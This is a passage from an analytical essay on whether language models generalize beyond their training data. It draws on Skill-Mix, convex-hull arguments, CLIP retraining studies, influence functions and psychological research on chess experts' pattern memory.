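The counting argument depends on how many skills each passage shows. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000. A 15-trillion-token corpus contains 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each passage shows five skills, the corpus covers less than 4 percent of the combinations. But a passage that shows ten skills contains 252 different groups of five, so 300 billion such passages could in principle cover every combination about nine times over. Most combinations are therefore guaranteed to be new only if short passages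 rarely show many skills at once.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the counting argument into a test. The researchers compiled 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and *modus ponens* (concluding Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model gets k skills and one topic, all chosen at random, and must write a text on that topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. This is hard for people too, and the researchers needed more than seven minutes for each of the four-skill questions they tried.

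Each model answered 100 questions for most values of k, with three attempts at each, and only the best counted. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They also reported stricter results, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill the text mentioned by name.

| Model and grading | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
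|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, strict | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, original | 28% | 2% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

*Share of questions with full marks.*

With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. The researchers estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, so counting alone can't show that most of the combinations were new. They relied instead on how rare the skills and topics are. If skills occur independently of each other, the average number of passages in the corpus for a given combination is at most:

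$$p_s^k \cdot p_t \cdot L$$

Here $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144 once common skills are excluded), $p_t$ is the average frequency of a topic (at most 0.0022), and $L$ is the number of sentences. By this bound, at most about 7 percent of five-skill combinations appear in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent under strict grading, so at least about 40 percent of its successes were new combinations. For six skills, the bound is 0.1 percent and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes should have been new.

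The result for five skills depends heavily on the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. If the data had ten times as many sentences as RedPajama, the bound would rise to about 70 percent, far above GPT-4's score. The bound for six skills would rise only to 1 percent. However, if the strict grading reused the original 100 questions, only about 32 of the six-skill questions would have had no common skill, so 8 percent would be two or three successful texts. The researchers also checked independence only for pairs of skills. Rhetorical devices probably cluster in speeches and advertisements, which would make some combinations more common than the formula assumes.

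Later papers have adapted the test for narrower purposes. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) used only single skills and pairs of skills, all from the rhetorical and literary categories. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used it to study a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and combined at most three skills. Neither repeats the full test on a leading model, so the scores above describe models that are long out of date.

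GPT-4 could have produced new combinations of skills by filling in templates. Every skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, and the prompt defined each one and gave an example, so a model could retrieve a pattern for each skill and fill its gaps with details about sewing. Success on unseen combinations is evidence against the model copying whole passages, but storage limits already make such copying implausible for most of its training data.

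However, retrieving the patterns separately would not have been enough. With one fewer sentence than skills, at least one sentence has to show two skills. GPT-4's score of 94 percent on pairs corresponds to about 97 percent per skill. If combining skills added no difficulty, it should have scored about 86 percent with five skills, but it scored 36 percent under the original grading. Most of the difficulty was evidently in fitting the skills together in a short text. Anyone who holds the template account has to explain how a model sometimes manages this, perhaps by adding templates for combining other templates. Whether that would still differ from generalization depends partly on how generalization is defined.

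## Whether coverage and generalization can be told apart

One reply to the coverage view is that coverage and generalization are compatible explanations, because a correct answer may depend on both the material in the training data and what the model does with it.

### What recombination leaves outside

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, ranks tasks by how much generalization they require. Repeating a fact requires none, imitating a writer's style requires some, and writing a new story requires a lot. *SoK* finds no clear line between memorization and generalization and doesn't draw one.

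Recombination makes it hard to tell coverage from generalization. Hardly anyone would call the train problem with new numbers out-of-distribution, and under the lookup-table theory, a prompt that joins two familiar but unrelated requests is in-distribution too. There is no obvious limit to which recombinations count, since every English sentence recombines known words and every step of a formal proof applies a known rule. If any recombination of seen material is in-distribution, so is the proof of an open conjecture, and the coverage view excludes nothing a model could write. If only the recombinations that models manage are in-distribution, calling a task "covered" means little more than that models can solve it.

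A defender of the coverage view can limit which combinations of familiar parts count as covered, for example by allowing only parts that don't affect each other. The problem with the late trains would then not be covered. But coverage would now depend mostly on the limit, because the training data can contain every rule a solution needs without showing which one to apply at each step. If a solution takes 20 steps and ten known rules could apply at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them useless.

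The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a definition of what lies beyond both interpolation and extrapolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats each known example as a point whose coordinates are its features. Predictions for new points then fall into three groups:

- **Interpolation** concerns weighted averages of the known points, with no negative weights. These averages fill the *convex hull*, the shape a tight skin around the points would enclose.
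- **Extrapolation** concerns points outside the hull that still lie on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the known points.
- **Hyperpolation** concerns points off that flat space, in a direction in which the known examples never vary.

Suppose that both trains leave at noon in every training problem. The delay is then always zero, and a problem with a late train requires hyperpolation. Ord gives an example in which hyperpolation works. The curve $\cos(\sqrt{x^2 + 400})$ looks arbitrary by itself, but it is a straight cut, 20 units from the centre, through the circular ripples $\cos(\sqrt{x^2 + y^2})$. Someone who sees only the curve can guess the ripples, because the whole surface is simpler than the cut. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the guess depends on a preference for simplicity.

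Ord suggests that current AI systems lack fundamental creativity partly because they are poor at hyperpolation. Under this definition, some problems can't be solved by recombining training data, but web data covers so many directions that most benchmark questions, including very hard ones, would fall inside the flat space it spans. For example, one training problem with a late train is enough to add delay as a direction, and every other delay then needs only interpolation or extrapolation.

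### New points are almost always outside the hull

People who think models can't generalize far often say that models only interpolate. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that this is false if interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data.

A two-dimensional example shows how the hull can be misleading. If the trains' speeds in three training problems are 40 and 40, 40 and 200, and 200 and 40 kilometres an hour, the hull is a triangle, and the speeds along its longest side add up to 240. A problem with two trains at 150 each is outside the triangle because the speeds add up to 300, even though each speed is within the range seen in training. But it is no harder for a program that has learned to add the speeds.

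As the number of dimensions grows, almost all new points fall outside the convex hull of the existing data. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, each with 100 unrelated measurements. A new patient's value for one measurement is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 values, so it lies between the old extremes with probability 99/101, or about 98 percent. The chance that all 100 values do so is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent. The chance that the new patient is inside the hull is even lower, because the hull is smaller than the box defined by these ranges.

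Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It takes a dataset $X$ of $N$ points, drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions, and one new point $x$ from the same ball:

$$\lim_{d \to \infty} P(x \in \text{Hull}(X)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

The threshold is about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions and 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem describes a limit. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

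A similar pattern holds for real images inside a trained network. Balestriero and colleagues used an image-recognition network that represents each picture as 512 numbers, and selected some of those numbers at random. With ten numbers, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. The researchers conclude that the models in use are extrapolating, that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes, and that the field needs better definitions.

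However, the result doesn't favour the generalization view. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that it holds even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. An item can be in-distribution, or nearly a copy of a training item, and still be outside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be computed in a different space. For example, two artificial neurons might each respond most strongly to one position on a line and less strongly to positions further away. Plotting the two responses against each other turns the line into a curve. A position halfway between two training positions is then off the straight segment that joins them, so it counts as extrapolation in the plot even though it is interpolation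 on the line.

To find a lower-dimensional description of the images, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in an image classifier's last internal layer and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

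Balestriero and colleagues had warned against such compression. Every corner of a cube is outside the hull of the other corners, and they showed that common methods for reducing a high-dimensional cube to fewer dimensions do not preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs, which may not include the shape of the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, though only to a limited extent. So whether the same network interpolates or extrapolates depends on how its internal space is described. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, which supports the call for a better definition. All this evidence comes from image classifiers, and language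 models may differ.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose researchers could agree on which items the training data covers. They still couldn't work out from the data alone what a model will do with the rest. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, illustrate this with a tiny language in which every text is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "aabb". Its texts obey two rules:

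1. The numbers of a's and b's are equal.
2. No a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training text begins this way. A model can still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter. It could also add "b" and stop. Nothing in the training data favours either continuation, as the standard measure of how far a model $q$ is from the true distribution $p$ makes clear:

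$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Any text $x$ that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore both score perfectly on new texts from the language and still disagree about every prompt that breaks the second rule.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on this language. Averaged over 20 training runs, it followed the first rule on 43.7 percent of prompts that broke the second, whereas an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models, adding a signal that rewarded following the first rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule on those prompts. The researchers attribute the first model's 43.7 percent to *inductive bias*, the tendencies that a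 network's design and training procedure bring to any data.

The argument survives in a weaker form even if web text is so varied that hardly any prompt is impossible, because very rare prompts hardly affect the loss. Suppose a prompt has one chance in a billion of occurring, and its two possible answers have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that swaps these probabilities prefers the wrong answer, but its average loss rises by less than a billionth of a bit. Reizinger and colleagues use a swap of this kind to prove a result about in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt. They show that, in a simplified setting, for a model that can learn this way there are others that can't, and the difference in loss can be as small as one likes. The proof shows only that such models exist, and ordinary training may never produce one.

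Even a complete inventory of the training data therefore wouldn't explain success on unusual prompts without an account of the learner's biases. Those biases aren't necessarily good, since the small transformer's outputs violated the rule more often than they followed it.

### Removing similar images, and then a whole style

Another way to separate the two explanations is to remove part of the training data, retrain the model and measure how much of the ability remains. Researchers have done this with CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on web images and their captions. CLIP became known for recognizing objects in sketches and cartoons. Models trained only on ImageNet's photographs do badly on such pictures, which are out-of-distribution for them. Sketches may not be out-of-distribution for CLIP, because the web is full of them.

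Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first confirmed that similarity matters. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate there. They then retrained it without the closest matches:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, using an embedding model to measure similarity.
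2. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than this photograph was.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest, and tested it.

After the deletion, the remaining web images were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage, its accuracy on the sketches should have fallen to about 14 percent, the level expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The retrained CLIP classified 44.8 percent of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2 percent before the deletion.

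The researchers themselves pointed out that the deletion left other images in the same style as the test images. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and simple graphics. Using the classifier, they estimated that at least 6.4 percent of the images left after the 2023 deletion were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions.

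| Study | Training data | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 201 million web and ImageNet images | Sketches | 50.2% |
| 2023 | The same, minus the 8.3 million most similar to the test | Sketches | 44.8% |
| 2024 | 57 million random web images | Renditions, average of seven tests | 39.6% |
| 2024 | 57 million natural images | Renditions, average of seven tests | 17.8% |
| 2024 | 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | Renditions, average of seven tests | 40.8% |

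The model trained only on natural images scored 39.7 percent on natural test images, slightly above the random-sample model's 37.0 percent, so it was not a worse model in general. But on most of the rendition tests, it was only about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on ordinary web images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

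The 2024 paper says that it directly challenges the 2023 one, but both measurements can be right because they remove different images from the training data. CLIP can do well on a test sketch without having trained on a near-copy of it, which counts against the image version of the item claim, but it does need to have trained on plenty of other sketches and drawings, as the practice claim would predict. The 2024 result weakens the 2023 paper's explanation that the scale and diversity of web data had taught CLIP features that generalize well beyond that data, since much of the diversity consisted of pictures in the style of the test.

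Some ability carried over from photographs, since 17.8 percent is far better than guessing among hundreds of kinds of object. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions gradually to sets of natural images of different sizes. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The value of a sketch in the training data depends on how many photographs accompany it, so no fixed share of the final score is due to the sketches. This is the best experimental support for the claim that coverage and generalization can't be cleanly separated.

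The experiment would be hard to repeat with text. Even with images, the researchers had to decide what counted as a rendition. They classed images with fine texture as natural and images with flat texture as renditions, and left out a large group that fitted neither description. Someone who wanted to remove all text in the style of the train problem would have to choose whether to delete only problems about trains, all problems about motion, or every text that divides a quantity by a rate.

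### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of removing documents and training again, researchers can estimate what the removal would have done. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more:

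$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^T H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta^*)$$

- $x$ is the document, and $\theta^*$ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- $\nabla_\theta L(x, \theta^*)$ describes how training on the document pushes the parameters.
- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)$ describes how a change in the parameters affects $f$, which here measures how well the model predicts a given answer.
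- $H^{-1}$ corrects for the fact that the training loss reacts much more to some changes in the parameters than to others.

The exact calculation is impossible for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. As a check, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

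"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions asked for things like the height of the tallest mountain, and the reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero.

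For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a method for solving the problem. Documents with an explanation of the slope calculation, or code for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions and among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

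Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these questions is "unlike retrieval". They also consider the opposite reading, that the models could be relying on rare documents missing from the sample of 5 million. Against this, they point out that the sample contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that weren't among the most influential. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for sums with small numbers. Their conclusion fits less well with a result from the larger model, where influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, although they think this may be noise. They also left out the fine-tuning data.

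There is good evidence that the models didn't retrieve stored answers to these questions, but it doesn't count against stored templates. One influential document was a short JavaScript function that computes the slope from the coordinates of two points, which is almost by definition a template with gaps to fill in. Ruis and colleagues infer that developers don't need to cover every case if the data demonstrates procedures well. An advocate of the coverage view could agree and say that the data covers the procedures.

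Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models with simple counts of phrases in their training data. In translation, for instance, they paired phrases from the source with phrases from the target. Slides for a 2025 talk by Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) use the German word "Morgen" and its translation "Tomorrow":

$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{Tomorrow} \mid \text{Morgen}) = \frac{C(\text{Tomorrow, Morgen})}{C(\text{Morgen})}$$

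Here $C$ is the number of documents that contain the words. If "Morgen" were in 1,000 documents and 50 of them also contained "Tomorrow", the estimate would be 0.05. The researchers then measured how closely the ranking of these estimates matched the ranking of the probabilities the model gave to the correct phrases. They call a strong match *distributional memorization* and treat a weak one as generalization.

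One study tested the Pythia models, whose training data of about 207 billion tokens is public, for a match between their outputs and that data. The match was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a correlation above 0.35 that rose with model size. On MMLU, the correlation fell as models grew and their scores improved. The researchers found no significant match for translation or GSM8K. They conclude that models rely on memorization for facts and on generalization for reasoning.

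The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The Pythia models answered fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly, and a model that fails at mathematics will also fail to match the phrase counts. Phrase counts also can't detect templates, since the train problem and the typist problem share a method but few phrases. A sentence from the slides shows how this happens: "The color of the sky is the same as the ocean." Its opening is rare, so counts predict the last word poorly. But the web often describes both the sky and the ocean as blue, and a model that combines these two facts will predict the word. This is generalization by the paper's definition but coverage by the assembly claim.

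Wang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt instructions to resemble the training data more or less closely. On TriviaQA, more similar wording helped, raising OLMo 7B's score from 29.8 to 36.4 percent. On GSM8K, less similar wording did better for every model, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points. No GSM8K score was above 8 percent, so these small differences are weak evidence about reasoning in capable models.

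### Generalization as a distance

If coverage and generalization can't be told apart, one option is to ask how far a model generalizes instead of whether it does. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, proposes treating generalization as a continuous spectrum, measured by how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. The post blames much of the dispute on treating "out of distribution" as a fixed category when its meaning changes with the context. On a spectrum, a model can be good at combinations of familiar material and poor at more distant tasks without being labeled as either generalizing or not.

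Some researchers have tried to define the distance formally. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) notes that the convex hull of the training data only shows whether a point is inside or outside it, and develops a measure of the degree of extrapolation from distances in the network's learned feature space. For text, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers all the models in a class that fit the training data perfectly. It defines their *extrapolation uncertainty* at distance δ as the worst performance of any of them on a text at most δ away from the training texts.

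This definition fits the example of the a's and b's well. The text "abaabb" differs from the permitted text "aaabbb" in only two letters, yet models with the same test loss complete its beginning differently. The uncertainty is therefore large even a short distance from permitted text, and each model's completion depends on its inductive bias.

The distance between two problems depends on how it is measured. A measure based on words would put the problem about trains travelling in the same direction close to the original and the typist problem far away, while a measure based on methods would do the reverse. Embeddings are a compromise, but the embedding model was also trained on web text, and its measure of similarity may not match that of the model under test.

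Distance is also harder to define when a solver can combine documents. The problem about the late trains may be far from each document on its own but close to a pair of them, one about meeting trains and one about averages. Its distance then depends on how many documents a solver may combine and how much each combination adds to the distance, which again raises the question of what counts as recombination. And if researchers choose the measure that best fits a model's past failures, it doesn't explain those failures unless it also predicts new ones.

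## Human expertise as pattern retrieval and the charge of a double standard

How far a model generalizes means little without something to compare it with, and the usual comparison is with people. Critics often contrast models that retrieve patterns with human experts who understand what they are doing. Defenders of the models reply that this is a double standard. Their objection runs as follows:

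1. Critics deny that a model understands a problem if it finds the answer by retrieving a stored pattern and adapting it.
2. Human experts also solve many problems by retrieving stored patterns and adapting them.
3. Nobody concludes from this that experts don't understand their fields.
4. Retrieval is therefore compatible with understanding, and critics must either drop the charge against models or extend it to experts.

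A critic can avoid the last step by naming a relevant difference between models and experts. Some critics accept the second step. Kambhampati illustrated approximate retrieval with a well-prepared job candidate, and *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* grants that people rely on stored patterns too. The dispute is therefore about how much of expertise is retrieval and what experts can do when retrieval fails. Psychologists have studied both questions most closely in chess.

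### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do but are better at thinking of the right ones. They can also look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and the master's advantage vanished, so the master evidently didn't have a better memory in general.

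Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered groups of pieces, or *chunks*, instead of single pieces. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between placements as the boundary between chunks. In middle-game positions, the first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces for the master and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, including a chain of pawns and a castled king with its neighbours.

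Another result resembles the evidence on contamination. In a test with nine positions from a puzzle book, the master recognized four within a second. He recalled 83 percent of the pieces in those four positions and 79 percent in the other five. Having seen the exact position before hardly helped this one player, because he already knew the patterns it contained.

*Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* repeats the textbook finding about random boards, but that finding needs a correction. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which had only three players. The advantage is small. An extra 400 points on the Elo chess rating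 scale corresponds to about one more piece recalled on a random board and about five more on a real one.

Experts in other fields, including music and programming, have a similar advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts recalled random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies.

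This correction strengthens the case for stored patterns. A random board contains a few familiar arrangements by chance, and a player who knows more arrangements will notice more of them. If experts relied only on grasping a position as a whole, they should have no advantage on random boards, which make no sense as a whole.

### How many patterns masters store

In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the number of patterns with a computer program that stored chunks and used them to rebuild positions. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the program did better than good amateurs but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a grandmaster's performance would require between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later authors usually quote 50,000, which is comparable to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker. Learning that many over ten years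 would mean about 14 a day.

Fifty thousand chunks contain very little information compared with what a language model can store. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting colour, and 64 squares, so recording a piece and its position takes less than 10 bits. A chunk of five pieces takes about 48 bits, and 50,000 chunks take about 2.4 million. The 8-billion-parameter model from the storage calculation could store 12,000 times as much. However, the 2.4 million bits don't include what masters know about each pattern, such as which moves suit it.

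The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimate was too high, because a player might store "king behind three pawns" only once and recognize it in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this idea with 25 players and mirrored positions. Reflecting a board left to right preserves every attack and defence, and almost always which side is winning, but it moves familiar patterns to squares where they rarely occur.

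| Players | Recall without left-right reflection | Recall with left-right reflection | Share of recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 81% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 78% |
| Class A (good amateurs) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 80% |

*Each column of results also includes boards with the colours exchanged, which made little difference.*

A program that stored every pattern with its exact location lost about as much as the players did, 11.4 points compared with their 10.3. Gobet and Simon concluded that players mostly store patterns for particular squares, which supports the larger estimate.

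The mirrored boards are a human counterpart to Mystery Blocksworld, the planning test with disguised names. Mirroring kept the structure of the positions but made them look unfamiliar, and performance fell by about a fifth. That figure isn't comparable with the models' results, because remembering a position is a different task from making a plan. But chess masters also perform worse after a superficial change, so such a drop can't by itself show that a solver lacks expertise.

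### Templates with gaps to fill

Small chunks can't explain everything masters remember. *Expert Chess Memory*, a replication of the 1973 study, found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the original study had. In the experiment with mirrored boards, the largest chunk in each position averaged 10.1 pieces for masters and 6.1 for Class A players.

Gobet and Simon developed *template theory* to account for such results. A chess template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master who sees a position from a familiar opening recognizes a few chunks, which call up the template. The master then corrects any standard details that don't match the board and fills the slots with perhaps three or four more chunks. Gobet and Simon suggest that a template may take hours to learn and that masters have several thousand.

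These are very similar to the templates that retrieval accounts attribute to language models. But a template in the memory experiments describes a chess position, while the rule for meeting trains is a method for solving a problem. Chunking theory connects the two through the hypothesis that each familiar pattern also brings a suitable action to mind, which would explain how masters see good moves so quickly. The recall experiments support this connection only indirectly, because rebuilding a board doesn't require choosing a move.

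In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein extended the argument from experts to brains in general. They argue that brains and artificial networks both have enough adjustable connections to fit a dense sample of experience directly and interpolate between the examples, without needing to find simple rules. A person who has seen thousands of faces from every angle can recognize faces without a theory of faces. If they are right, ordinary perception depends on coverage too. But the paper is theoretical and leaves open how deliberate reasoning could arise from such fitting. People also recognize faces all day, whereas the critics are mainly concerned with problems outside a solver's experience.

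### When patterns mislead or don't come to mind

Experts who rely on patterns should make mistakes when a familiar pattern fits a problem badly. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave chess players positions with two solutions, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Stronger experts were less susceptible.

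Bilalić and colleagues also describe experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma. In one, six chess players chose the best solution 11 percent of the time and a familiar but inferior one 67 percent of the time. For a similar group, Saariluoma moved one piece in each position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and that group found the best solution 69 percent of the time. The first group was evidently able to find the best solution too, but the familiar one kept them from doing so.

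Even a few minutes of practice can have this effect. In a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins, people solved five water-measuring puzzles with the same method. They then received a puzzle that required a simpler method, and 64 percent failed it. In a control group that hadn't done the first five puzzles, only 5 percent failed. If a language model did this, many people would say it had matched the puzzle to a template without understanding it.

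People also fail to retrieve patterns that would help them. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with the *radiation problem*, in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10 percent of students found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing an army among several roads, because a large force on any one road would set off mines. Roughly 30 percent of these students solved the problem. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, about 75 percent did.

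The fortress story could count as a semantic duplicate of the radiation problem, much like the pairs of programming tasks that share an algorithm. Most of the students didn't use the story until someone gave them a hint, even though they had read it minutes earlier. So coverage doesn't guarantee success for people, and failing on a reworded problem doesn't distinguish a model from them. But these students had no special training, and people who compared two such stories beforehand did better. The radiation problem is also of little use for testing language models now, because it appears in so many psychology textbooks.

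### What experts do besides retrieve

The same research gives critics a possible answer to the objection. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is a blunder instead of second best. Every expert avoided it, as did most of the novices. Their eye movements showed they gradually stopped attending to it. Experts may get a move from memory, but they also check its consequences, at least well enough to reject a bad one.

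In some theories of skill, people also have a fallback. In Gordon Logan's theory, which Bilalić and colleagues summarize, a person starts with a slow general method and stores each solution. On later problems, the method and the stored solutions race to produce an answer. Memory wins more often with practice, but the person can still use the slow method on problems that memory doesn't cover. A child who has learned that 6 + 7 is 13 can still get the answer by counting.

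Kambhampati similarly describes reinforcement learning as compiling reasoning into retrieval, but in his account an outside program does the checking during training. The critics' best argument is therefore that experts understand their fields because they can check a retrieved answer and work out a new one when it fails. A good deal of evidence supports this description of experts, but it doesn't settle whether models can do the same. On the disguised planning problems, GPT-4 almost always failed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually succeeded.

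### Learning from fewer examples

Critics also point out that people need far less data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen more than 100,000 times as much text. If it needs that much to reach a similar level, it presumably learns less from each example, as one would expect of a system that depends on coverage.

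A common answer is that evolution has already trained the brain. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* treats the genome as a store of information similar to long-term memory. This can explain only so much, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, or roughly 6 billion bits in total. That is about a fifth of the estimated capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the genome has to specify the whole body. Evolution also can't have prepared anyone for English grammar or chess openings, which are far too recent.

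Evolution could have made people better learners by giving them inductive biases that suit the world. Learners with better biases generalize further from the same examples, which is what critics say people do, so this explains the critics' observation without refuting it.

Culture is a weaker answer. Teachers and textbooks must save people a lot of time by giving them well-chosen examples in a sensible order, but a language model gets much of the same culture from its training text, in far larger amounts than any person could read. Children can also see and touch what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, so comparing only the number of words exaggerates the difference, though probably not by a factor of 100,000.

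The amount of data a model needs for training is also separate from what it can do once trained. An adult who learns a card game in one evening draws on decades of experience. The closest equivalent for a model is learning the game from a prompt after pretraining, and models can often learn a simple rule from two or three examples in a prompt. Comparing how much data people and models need gives strong evidence that they learn differently, but weaker evidence about how far a trained model can generalize.

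### New games and new fields

People can learn a game they have never seen by reading its rules. This seems to require more than retrieval, but it also depends heavily on prior knowledge. Most new board games have turns, pieces and a way to win, which players already know from other games. To measure how much people depend on such knowledge, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) so that players could no longer recognize things like ladders and enemies by sight. The underlying game was the same, but the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20.

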